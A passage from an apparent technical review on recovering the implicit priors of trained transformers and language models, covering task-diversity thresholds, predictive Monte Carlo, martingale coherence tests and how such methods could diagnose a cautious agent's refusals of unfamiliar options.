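A cautious agent could have either kind of prior. Suppose it trained on four unfamiliar options, with θ equal to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These values average 0.25, which is also the mean of Beta(2,6). After five straight successes, the memorizing forecast is 0.38 and the generalizing forecast under Beta(2,6) is 0.54. The memorizing forecast responds to evidence but can never exceed 0.4. If the safe payoff falls to 0.35, the memorizing agent accepts the unfamiliar option after three straight successes and the generalizing agent after two, while an agent with a fixed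 rule still refuses.

### The task-diversity threshold

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main transformer performed like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved towards the generalizing predictor, even though this gave it a higher error on the training tasks than the memorizing predictor's.

To find where the change happens, the experimenters trained on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training favored memorizing up to a *task-diversity threshold* between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, it brought the predictions closer to the generalizing predictor.

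Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had memorized only a blurred version of each task. They replaced every task in the memorizing prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

They call the result non-Bayesian because the transformer departs from the ideal solution for its training distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the generalizing predictor is also Bayesian, but with the wider distribution as its prior. This reply seems right for a study of caution, because above the threshold the network still combines evidence as a Bayesian would, but with a different prior from the one its designers would calculate from the list of training tasks.

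The number of training tasks isn't enough to tell which prior a network has, because the threshold depends on the network and the problem. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and training it four times as long made no difference. With larger transformers, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of hidden weights doubled. Weight decay, which penalizes large values in the network, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), 362 tasks were enough for a two-layer transformer to generalize on a similar eight-weight problem. Other kinds of task diversity matter too. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured diversity differently in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* and also found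 a transition from specialized to general solutions.

### Transient generalization

A network can also change its prior during training. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) trained transformers on the same kind of regression problem. With between 2^7 and 2^11 tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it matched that of the generalizing predictor, then rose as the network specialized in its training tasks. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with 16 to 128 tasks. With very few tasks, their networks memorized without generalizing first, and with 362 or more they generalized and continued to do so.

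An agent could therefore respond well to good news about an unfamiliar option halfway through training and stop responding by the end. Its training score would keep improving, so an experimenter could not detect the change from the score. To learn how the final agent behaves, the experimenter has to test that agent, and testing earlier saved versions would also be worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which the favored solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

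n × loss + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. The first term grows faster, so a simple solution can win early and a more accurate one later. Suppose the memorizing solution has a λ higher by 10 and a loss lower by 0.01. It takes over after about 9,100 examples. If its loss is lower by only 0.001, as might happen with more tasks, it needs about 117,000.

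This is an analogy, because networks learn by gradient descent rather than by Bayesian inference over their weights. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of complexity partly support it. The complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and exceeded that of the generalizing networks at about the point where the temporary generalization began. But the formula implies that networks always end up memorizing, and in the experiments they never did above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons, and leave the question open.

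### A weighted mixture of the two

Wurgaft and colleagues turn a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They model a transformer's forecast as

w × memorizing forecast + (1 − w) × generalizing forecast,

where the weight w depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks. The log odds of memorizing, log[w/(1 − w)], are

γN^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the number of training steps, L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, so K_M grows with the number of tasks its predictor must store. They fitted the remaining parameters, α, β and γ, to the transformers' forecasts.

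For regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the forecasts on average, and it also fit well for draws from urns and for a classification task. It correctly predicted that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. However, in three of the classification settings, getting a good fit required multiplying the complexity of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

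Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute what happens above the threshold. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorizing one. For example, if the distance to the generalizing predictor falls from 10 to 8 while the distance to the memorizing predictor falls from 30 to 22, the network is approaching the generalizing predictor, as Raventós and colleagues reported, but also becoming relatively more like the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues think that networks would probably memorize eventually in the settings they examined, though this might take very long training.

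The weight w stays the same whatever evidence the agent sees within a task, which matters for a cautious agent. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would revise that weight too. The table compares the two for the earlier example, starting from even weights.

| Straight successes | Memorizing forecast | Generalizing forecast | Mixture with fixed weights | Mixture with Bayesian weights |
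|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

After twenty successes, the Bayesian has nearly ruled out the four training options. The fixed mixture still gives them half the weight, and its forecast will never exceed 0.7. An agent that behaved like the fixed mixture would be neither a Bayesian with a single prior nor following a simple cautious rule. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only on sequences from the training tasks, so it's unclear whether a transformer's mixture weights would stay fixed after a run of successes that none of its training tasks would plausibly produce.

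### Predictive Monte Carlo

The comparisons so far need a list of candidate priors. The method that recovered a coin forecaster's prior in the earlier calculation, which Aswadi and colleagues call *predictive Monte Carlo*, needs no candidates. It also needs no access to the network's activations, unlike the probes in the previous section, which an experimenter has to train on a known posterior. It only requires a network that forecasts the next observation as a full probability distribution. The steps are:

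1. Give the network a history, which may be empty.
2. Draw the next observation at random from the network's forecast, add it to the history, and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Calculate the task's hidden parameter from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
4. Start again from the original history, many times over, and collect the results.

If the history was empty, the collected values are samples from the network's implicit prior. Otherwise they are samples from its implicit posterior.

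In the main example, a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior on θ, the probability of a one, sees 32 tosses: 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior is Beta(6,28), with density proportional to θ^5 × (1 − θ)^27. Its mean is 6/34, or about 0.18, and its standard deviation is 0.064. Aswadi and colleagues had the transformer add 450 tosses to the sequence, and repeated this 1,000 times.

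The results spread out because the network learns from the tosses it generates. It should give the first one a probability of 6/34, then raise its forecast to 7/35 if it draws a one or lower it to 6/35 if it draws a zero. Small early differences therefore make the sequences diverge, and each settles near its own value of θ. Under the exact forecasts, the shares of ones would have a standard deviation of 0.062, slightly below the 0.064 of Beta(6,28) because the sequences are finite. A network that always forecast 0.18 would produce shares with a standard deviation of only 0.017. The spread therefore measures how much the network could still learn. In the experiment, the recovered distribution closely followed Beta(6,28).

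### What the method recovered

Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to three families of tasks, training a separate transformer for each number of tasks. In the first, the network predicts the color of balls drawn from an urn with twelve colors. In the second, it solves the eight-weight regression problem. In the third, it predicts a sequence of ten symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbol before it.

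With only a few training tasks (eight urns, eight regression problems or four symbol processes), the recovered prior matched the list of training tasks in every family. The recovered posterior matched the memorizing posterior when the prompt came from a training task. The match was looser for the symbol processes, which have 90 free parameters. The posteriors also reproduced the task-diversity threshold and transient generalization. For example, with 32 regression tasks, the posterior first moved towards the generalizing posterior and later towards the memorizing one.

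The exception was a regression prompt with eight examples from a new task, given to a network trained on eight other tasks. The recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network had some other belief or the conditions that make the method valid didn't hold.

The coverage problem from the first section could explain either one. Two randomly drawn lists of eight weights differ by a squared distance of 16 on average. Predictions based on even the closest of the eight training tasks would usually have errors several times larger than the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a prompt from a new task practically never occurs in training. The urn network, by contrast, matched the memorizing posterior even on a prompt from a new urn, but a short run of draws from a new urn is less extreme because the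 training urns could usually have produced it.

The same could happen when an experimenter forces a long run of successes on an agent trained only on poor options. The recovered "posterior" may then not match any belief the agent had before.

### Why matching predictions can hide different posteriors

Earlier studies mostly compared a network's predictions with the reference predictors'. Aswadi and colleagues describe a case with two hidden weights where this fails. The network is given one example, with inputs (1, 1) and an output of 1, so the two weights should add up to about 1. Under a normal prior, both weights are probably near 0.5. Under a prior in which many weights are zero, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but the example doesn't determine which.

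The average weights are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. If the next inputs are (1, −1), the output is the difference between the weights, and both posteriors give an average prediction of zero. But zero is the most likely output under the normal prior, while under the other it is probably close to 1 or −1. If an output of −1 meant serious damage, a cautious agent would need to tell these two cases apart.

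Panwar and colleagues recovered the weights implied by a transformer's predictions by collecting its predictions at many inputs and solving the resulting equations. This gives only the average weights. In one of their experiments, the first weight was 3 in half the tasks and −3 in the other half, so its average before any examples was zero, a value that no task had.

Comparing full forecasts is better, but one forecast still isn't enough, as Beta(2,6) and Beta(20,60) showed earlier. If two networks made the same forecasts after every history, and both met the conditions below, they would have the same prior. Predictive Monte Carlo gets its extra information from the network's forecasts after long histories that the network itself generated, so its results are only as good as those forecasts. Aswadi and colleagues kept the generated sequences within the length used in training.

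### The conditions and why they are hard to verify

For coins, urns and regression, the main condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the network must give a sequence of observations the same probability in any order. De Finetti's theorem then guarantees that the network generates sequences as if it had drawn a hidden parameter once and produced independent observations from it. For a coin, that parameter is the share of heads in an endless sequence. For the symbol processes, two sequences need equal probability only if they have the same first symbol and the same transition counts, but the network must also keep returning to every symbol.

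An ideal forecaster for these tasks meets the conditions, but a trained network only approximates one. Showing that the order of past evidence doesn't affect a network's forecasts isn't enough to show that it meets them. Panwar and colleagues shuffled the examples in a regression prompt and found that performance stayed the same. The fixed mixture in the table would pass a similar test, because both of its forecasts depend only on the counts. But it isn't exchangeable, since it gives "success, success, failure" a probability of 0.05014 and "success, failure, success" 0.05003. The difference is tiny here, but a mixture with fixed weights has no single prior for the method to recover.

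Weaker conditions can also be enough. One is the martingale property from the earlier calculation, under which the network's forecasts have no predictable drift. Others allow drift that fades quickly enough. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Ng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets upward and downward drifts cancel out.

After any one history of coin tosses, an experimenter can calculate the drift exactly from two more forecasts. But the conditions cover histories of every length that the network might generate, and there are more than a billion histories of thirty tosses alone. If the observations are continuous, estimating the drift after even one history takes many samples. Aswadi and colleagues report that Fortini and colleagues' tests gave good results for a small coin forecaster, but were inconclusive for TabPFN,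 a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, because they needed too many samples.

Aswadi and colleagues did not verify the conditions for their own networks. A match between the recovered distribution and a known prior or posterior is good evidence that the method worked. The method is therefore least secure when an experimenter doesn't know what prior to expect, which is also when it would be most useful.

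The experimenter can run a partial check without a known answer. They can weight each θ sampled from the empty prompt by its probability of producing the 5 ones and 27 zeros, then compare the weighted samples with those from the filled prompt. If the two distributions differ, the network isn't updating the recovered prior by Bayes' rule, or the samples don't represent its beliefs.

### Reading an agent's assumed chance of harm

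To use predictive Monte Carlo on a cautious agent, the experimenter needs the agent to forecast what will happen if it tries the unfamiliar option. In the regression experiments, the experimenters drew each new set of inputs and the network supplied only the output. An experimenter could similarly specify "try the unfamiliar option" at every step and let the network generate the outcomes. The share of harmful outcomes in each sequence would be a sample from the agent's prior over the chance of harm.

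The first forecast gives the average chance of harm, and the samples also show how the agent expects harm to be distributed across options. Suppose two agents both put the first chance of harm at 25%. One assumes that every unfamiliar option does harm a quarter of the time, so about 25% of the outcomes in each of its sampled sequences will be harmful. The other assumes that a quarter of the options always do harm and the rest never do, so the outcomes in each of its sequences will be either all harmful or all harmless. A single harmless trial should leave the first agent's forecast at 25% and lower the second's to zero. The first agent's prior is so narrow that it amounts to a stored forecast, and the experimenter can discover this from the samples without showing the agent any evidence.

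An agent that outputs only actions gives no such sequences. Its choices show whether it values the unfamiliar option above or below the safe one, but they provide no outcomes to feed back in. A network that predicts a single number also gives too little information. Raventós and colleagues' transformers predicted single numbers, so Aswadi and colleagues had to train new ones that assign probabilities to 256 ranges of values.

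An experimenter could add a forecasting output to an action-only agent, but training the whole network to use it would change the agent. Freezing the network and training only the new output avoids this, but the output is then a probe and may read a belief that the agent never uses. With any agent that both forecasts and acts, the experimenter should also check that its choices follow from its forecasts. If the recovered posterior puts an option's expected payoff at 0.4 and exploring has no further value, the agent should choose the option over a safe payoff of 0.35 but not over one of 0.45. An agent that declines the option both times may have a sound belief about it and a separate rule that keeps it from acting on that belief.

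## Predicting a trained transformer's errors from its training prior

The previous section inferred a network's prior from its forecasts. An experimenter who knows the training distribution can instead calculate how much error a Bayesian predictor with that prior would make in conditions absent from training, then check whether the network's error matches. Feder and Urbanke did this with small transformers that forecast the next symbol in a sequence. Their reference predictor, *informed Bayes*, is given the family of sources behind the training sequences and the prior over that family, but not which source produced the current sequence. Neither predictor gets any signal when the test conditions change.

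### What a prior is worth in bits

The simplest test uses the two coin priors from the first section. One transformer trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another trained on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. Feder and Urbanke gave both transformers the same sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and added up the log loss over 256 forecasts.

A forecaster who doesn't know at the start which of two equally likely biases is right loses one bit in total as a result, however long the sequence. (With m equally likely possibilities, the loss is at most log₂ m bits.) Under the uniform prior, the loss keeps growing slowly with the number of tosses and comes to about 3.3 bits here. The narrower, two-point prior should therefore reduce the loss by about 2.3 bits. On the test sequences, it reduced the loss by 2.290 bits for informed Bayes and 2.293 bits for the transformer.

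A bias that the prior rules out causes a much larger total loss, because the loss continues with every toss. If the true bias is 0.4, informed Bayes with the two-point prior settles on 0.2 and loses 0.151 bits on every further toss. After 256 tosses, the transformer trained on the two-point prior was losing 0.130 bits per toss, while the one trained on all biases was losing 0.003. The two-point transformer's error was roughly as predicted, but the match was visibly worse than for coins from its training distribution.

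The closest of these experiments to fading caution switches the bias from 0.2 to 0.8 partway through. Under the two-point prior, each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 128 tosses at 0.2, tails lead by about 77, so it takes about another 128 tosses at 0.8 for heads to catch up. At that point, informed Bayes was still losing 0.569 bits per toss and the transformer 0.598. When the switch came after 64 tosses instead, both had recovered almost completely by toss 256.

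In between, the transformer sometimes adapted faster than the reference, and at one point after the later switch its loss was 0.174 bits lower. Only about one training sequence in 10^26 would have equal numbers of heads and tails after 256 tosses, so training did almost nothing to shape these forecasts directly. It is surprising that they came as close to the reference as they did.

### Scrambled labels

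The four main tests use sources with 64 symbols, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In the first two tests, each symbol stands for a square on an 8-by-8 board. The row and the column change independently, each with its own table of transition probabilities. Every sequence has new tables, but a symbol always stands for the same square. A predictor that uses this structure can learn two 8-by-8 tables instead of one 64-by-64 table.

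Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 labels at random and kept the new labels fixed throughout each test sequence. The next row, as the predictors read it, now depends on the current column as well. Informed Bayes can't represent this, because its prior gives zero probability to any source in which the two coordinates interact. If U and V are the current row and column as read with the old labels, and U′ and V′ the next ones, its lasting loss per symbol is

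H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, once the quantities after the bar are known. The formula gives 2.237 bits for one group of sources. That is the limit for an endless sequence. After 1,024 symbols, informed Bayes was losing 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer 2.309. With the original labels, both would have been losing less than 0.07. For a second group of sources, the limit was 0.966 bits, and the measured losses were 1.039 and 1.040.

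The match was worse early on. After 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer lost 0.209 bits more than informed Bayes in the first group, while four-layer models lost about 0.062 bits more.

A Bayesian should fail this relabeling test, unlike the one in an earlier section, because here the meaning of the labels is part of the prior. Dalal and colleagues also found that a stable meaning matters. Their transformer handled arbitrary symbols well, with an error of 0.009 bits, when each symbol kept one meaning throughout training. Networks can learn to treat the labels as uncertain if their meanings vary during training. In a smaller problem with 16 symbols, Feder and Urbanke changed the encoding in every training sequence. Eight-layer transformers learned to infer the encoding, and after 1,024 symbols they were losing 0.040 bits per symbol, compared with 0.038 for informed Bayes.

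### One change or two

Another test starts with an ordinary sequence and replaces one or both of the transition tables after 256 symbols. Informed Bayes treats the tables as fixed, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new and recovers slowly. Its forecast is the product of a row forecast and a column forecast, so the losses from the two coordinates add, and replacing both tables should increase the loss by exactly twice as much as replacing one.

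After 1,024 symbols, one new table had raised the transformer's loss by 0.173 bits. Doubling the unrounded figure gives a prediction of 0.345 bits for two new tables, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. Only the factor of two was fixed in advance, since the 0.173 was measured on the transformer.

Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and symmetrically passes this test. A simple program that kept separate frequencies for the last fifty row moves and the last fifty column moves would also pass, but it would recover from the change far sooner. The total loss is more informative about how the transformer weighs old evidence. With two new tables, the total loss was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for informed Bayes.

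### When evidence from elsewhere helps

The other two tests stay within the training family but examine particular moments in a sequence. One examines forecasts made when the current symbol has just appeared for the first time, so the predictor has never seen what follows it. In one family of sources, some symbols are common whichever symbol comes before them, and the predictor has to learn which, so seeing what followed other symbols helps. After 64 symbols, this experience made informed Bayes's forecasts 0.799 bits better than a uniform forecast, and the transformer's 0.793 bits better.

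In a control family, the symbols share no such preference, so the right forecast for a new symbol is uniform. A transformer trained on that family made nearly uniform forecasts, with an excess loss of about 0.0005 bits or less. A simple predictor that always used the overall symbol counts had an excess loss of 0.337 bits in one of these comparisons. The two transformers had each learned from their training family whether to generalize from one symbol to another.

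The last test is about when it helps to copy, that is, to expect a symbol to be followed by whatever followed it before. A *depth* setting controls how much the next symbol depends on the current one. At depth zero the two are independent, so looking for patterns in the order can only make predictions worse. To measure how much the order helped, Feder and Urbanke compared a transformer trained on ordinary sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn frequencies but not which symbols tend to follow which. For the Bayesian predictors, they compared informed Bayes with a version that uses only frequencies.

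At depth three, after 64 symbols, knowledge of the order improved informed Bayes's predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263. The transformers had learned when copying helps. At depth zero, where it doesn't, knowledge of the order made both kinds of predictor worse, as expected. After 32 symbols, informed Bayes was worse by 0.031 bits and two transformers were worse by between 0.061 and 0.067, about twice as much.

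### Why a predicted error says more than a success

Training selects for success, so a network may do well on its training distribution by any mechanism that works there. But training does not reward a loss of 2.3 bits per symbol on scrambled labels. A network with a broader prior would eventually lose less, and there is no reason to expect that particular loss from a network that had stored a table of common sequences. The prediction of 2.3 bits also has no parameters that the experimenter could adjust after seeing the result.

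This argument applies to the coins outside the prior, the scrambled labels and the changed tables. It is weaker for new symbols and copying, because those situations occur in training, where log loss directly favors the Bayesian forecast. Those two tests are still useful because a good average could hide a large error in one kind of situation.

In an earlier paper, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) also found that networks inherit the errors of their priors. They trained networks on flips of a coin whose bias changed at hidden times, using two different priors over when it changed, and tested them on sequences with a third pattern of changes. Networks trained on one prior had about the same loss as the exact Bayesian algorithm for that prior. Networks trained on the other did slightly better than their exact algorithm, and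 those that had matched it best in training seemed to be the least robust.

A network whose error matches the prediction may not be computing a posterior, since a different calculation could produce the same losses. The match does exclude every calculation that would have produced a different error, so the strength of the test depends on which alternatives the experimenter has considered.

### Writing down a cautious agent's mistakes in advance

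The same method could test an agent's caution. Suppose an agent trains in episodes of 40 rounds. In each round it chooses between a safe lever that pays 0.5 and a colored lever that pays 1 or nothing, then sees what the colored lever paid or would have paid. As with the two coins, the colored lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 in friendly episodes and 0.2 in hostile ones. Sixteen in 17 episodes are hostile. The lever's color sometimes changes partway through an episode, but its probability of paying stays the same.

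The prior odds that the episode is hostile are 16 to 1. Each success divides the odds by four, and each failure multiplies them by four. The colored lever is the better choice once "friendly" is more likely than "hostile", so the Bayesian agent pulls it when successes lead failures by at least three.

Two comparison agents follow rules triggered by features. One follows the "color rule" and never pulls a colored lever. The other follows the "last-three rule" and pulls a colored lever only if its last three results in that color were successes. In training, the Bayesian agent earns about 20.6 per episode, the last-three agent about 20.2 and the color-rule agent exactly 20.

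The experimenter now makes the colored lever harmless, so that it gives a reward of 1 in each of 20 test rounds. Each refusal forfeits 0.5. The table shows the number of refusals each account predicts, with the total forfeited reward in brackets.

| History before the 20 harmless rounds | Bayesian agent | Color rule | Last-three rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (1.5) | 20 (10) | 3 (1.5) |
| Five failures | 8 (4) | 20 (10) | 3 (1.5) |
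| Ten failures | 13 (6.5) | 20 (10) | 3 (1.5) |
| Ten successes with a lever of another color | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 3 (1.5) |

With no earlier history, the Bayesian agent and the last-three rule forfeit the same amount, so that test alone would not distinguish them. Adding failures does, because each failure should make the Bayesian agent wait for exactly one more success. Changing the color tests whether earlier evidence carries over. A second agent, trained in episodes where each new color brings a new level of danger, should refuse three times after the change. The Bayesian account therefore predicts that the two agents will differ, much as the two transformers did when they were given a new symbol.

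The agent can also lose reward indefinitely. As with the coins, the Bayesian forecast for the colored lever can never exceed 0.8, so if the safe lever yields 0.9, the agent should refuse the harmless lever forever and lose 0.1 per round. If the safe lever yields 0.75, the agent should refuse four times and then accept. An agent following the color rule would also refuse forever at 0.9, so the experimenter needs to test both payoffs to distinguish the two, and training must have included a range of safe payoffs.

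In larger tasks, nobody may be able to calculate the forfeited reward exactly. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit for Thompson sampling. Using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

2 × H² × D × B,

where H is the number of rounds, D is the total variation distance between the two priors, and B is the largest possible difference between the options' average payoffs. The limit can be very loose. In a 20-round version of the example, if friendly episodes were one percentage point more common than the agent assumed, the formula would allow a loss of 2.4, although even the worst possible choices would lose only 6. The proof also doesn't cover agents that switch abruptly at a threshold, as the Bayesian agent in the table does.

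### When the prediction fails

An agent can refuse the wrong number of times without following a stored rule, because it may have seen too few similar episodes in training. Only about one training episode in 250,000 opens with five failures and then eight successes. About one in 2.4 billion opens with ten failures and then 13 successes, so a wrong number of refusals in that row of the table would be weak evidence of a stored rule.

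Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, studied this problem in transformers trained on artificial datasets to make Bayesian forecasts. Overall, the networks' forecasts matched careful numerical calculations of the correct ones very closely. The remaining errors were mostly in settings that were rare in training, and some persisted in larger models. Networks that differed only in their random seeds and training data also disagreed with one another.

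The experimenter can use that disagreement as a check by training several copies of the cautious agent and giving each the same test. If the copies refuse three, nine and 20 times, training probably left the response undetermined. If they all refuse 20 times, a shared rule is more likely, though they could also share a limitation. Hülskamp and colleagues point out that disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

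The gap between a transformer and its Bayesian reference also depends on the amount of evidence. In an experiment on composed tasks, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that the largest gap fell from 0.582 with one demonstration to 0.027 with 64. For several of Feder and Urbanke's sources, the gap was largest at intermediate lengths, where the posterior had moved away from the prior but was not yet nearly certain.

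Some failures may be systematic. *Universal priors* (2026) models a transformer on sequences longer than those in training as a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to some power α, which makes all evidence count for more or less than it should. With α = 0.5, the agent in the example would refuse 5, 10 and 15 times in the first three rows of the table instead of 3, 8 and 13. Neither rule predicts the new counts, so an experimenter who listed only the exact Bayesian predictions might wrongly reject the prior.

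Feder and Urbanke's evidence comes from synthetic sources with at most 64 symbols and transformers with at most 26 million parameters, and some comparisons use a single training run. Their networks only make forecasts, which give more information than a count of refusals. Three refusals at a safe payoff of 0.5 are consistent with any prior odds from 16 to just under 64, so the experimenter would need to test several payoffs to narrow the range. If the agent saw only the results of its own choices, the predictions would also have to account for the value of exploring.

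## Language models whose training prior is unknown

Feder and Urbanke could predict a transformer's errors because they had designed the sources it trained on. A large language model also learns from something like a task distribution. Its training documents depend on facts that the text may never state, such as the author's opinions or the rule behind a table, and a model that infers these facts early predicts the rest of the document better. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats learning from examples in a prompt as meta-learning of this kind, with tasks drawn from a prior P(f), but leaves P(f) unspecified. Nobody can list the tasks behind trillions of words of text or say how probable each one is, so nobody can compute a Bayes-optimal reference agent.

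When the training prior is unknown, a single reaction to evidence proves little, because a model that repeats a warning after ten reports of harmless use may have a strong prior. An experimenter can still check whether the model's updates are consistent with one another. These *coherence tests* look for patterns that Bayesian updating produces under any prior. One example is the martingale property from the earlier calculation, which means that forecasts have no predictable drift.

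### The first martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They showed a model a list of outcomes and had it generate more, feeding each one back in. The generated outcomes contain no new information about the world, so if the model is Bayesian, the last one should have the same distribution as the first when averaged over many sequences. Aswadi and colleagues later used the same procedure to recover priors, though only from small transformers with known training distributions.

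The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of them now several generations old. Falck and colleagues used three kinds of data:

- tosses of a coin that came up heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1
- short text records of patients, in which 70% of those with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without it

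One statistic measured whether the average outcome shifted along the generated sequence. Another measured whether an outcome predicted a later change. For example, a model that tends to repeat its last toss and then forgets it will produce more heads immediately after a head than ten tosses later. Under Bayesian updating, both statistics should be zero apart from sampling noise. Falck and colleagues estimated that noise by running a Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior. The choice of prior hardly mattered, since using a Beta(1,11) prior instead changed the noise estimates by only about 0.0001 in one comparison.

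When the models had seen 50 tosses and generated 25, most passed, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, failures were more common. On the normal data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and on the patient records both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

A model that only approximates Bayesian updating is more likely to fail a test on a longer sequence. If it departs from Bayesian updating with a probability of 1% at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences. They concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian, which is right if "Bayesian" means exact updating from one prior. The failures they found don't rule out approximate updating, and some may come from later training. They suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why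 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the larger GPT-3.

A model that had stopped learning would pass both tests, but its generated sequences would vary too little, like those of the fixed coin forecast in the discussion of predictive Monte Carlo. Falck and colleagues therefore added a third statistic, which measures the spread between sequences and how fast it shrinks with more tosses. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian forecaster.

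### Answering the same question repeatedly

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each answered the same question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in context. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently.

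Llama often settled on a worse belief than its first one. On a commonsense benchmark, its average over a long run of answers favored the correct option for 50% of questions, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Starting from five independent answers brought the figure back to 78%. A model can therefore drift away from a good belief and then look coherent, so an experimenter who waits for the forecasts to settle may not be measuring the model's initial belief.

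Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, and Llama's accuracy stayed about the same. But a model that ignored its earlier answers would have no drift either, so passing the test after such training is weak evidence of a posterior. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

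### What order effects cost

Transformers normally receive information about the position of each word, so the same examples in a different order can produce a different forecast. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure how much this costs. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q the model's forecast for one order of the examples, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

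average of KL(b, q) = KL(b, q̄) + J,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and J, which is never negative, is the extra loss from relying on a single order.

Suppose the correct forecast is 0.6 and the model gives 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for the other. Its average excess loss is 0.031 bits, all of it J, because the averaged forecast is exactly right. If the model then chooses between this option and a safe payoff of 0.65, it declines the option after the first order and accepts it after the second. An order effect that adds very little to the forecasting loss can therefore reverse a cautious choice.

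With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per forecast for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. Chlon and colleagues gave every example in the 7B model's prompt the same position numbers, which cut the variance between orderings of the examples by a factor of 21 and raised the loss only slightly. In another task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss about fivefold. On 1,200 general-knowledge questions, reordering the examples typically moved the probability of the correct answer by 0.016 and rarely changed which answer was most probable.

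Order effects may grow as the prompt gets longer. According to *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), the spread between orders grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items if the effect of swapping neighboring items falls in inverse proportion to their position.

Some sensitivity to order is legitimate, as it was for options that could turn bad partway through a task. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that order may also carry information when someone chooses each observation based on earlier ones. A conversation about a risky action often has both features, so a fair test would use a fixed list of outcomes and tell the model that the list is in random order.

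Some methods depend on coherent updating and try to enforce it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) encourages forecasts that don't depend on the order of the data and filters out non-Bayesian samples. That may improve its uncertainty estimates, but the filtered samples no longer represent how the model normally updates.

### Fitting a simple prior as examples accumulate

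An experimenter can also guess a simple prior and test whether it predicts how the model's forecasts change with more examples. Chlon and colleagues did this for sequences of four possible symbols. After seeing one symbol, a forecaster that uses only observed frequencies gives that symbol a probability of 1. A Bayesian forecaster whose prior counts as half an observation of each symbol gives it 0.5, and one whose prior counts as a full observation of each gives it 0.4.

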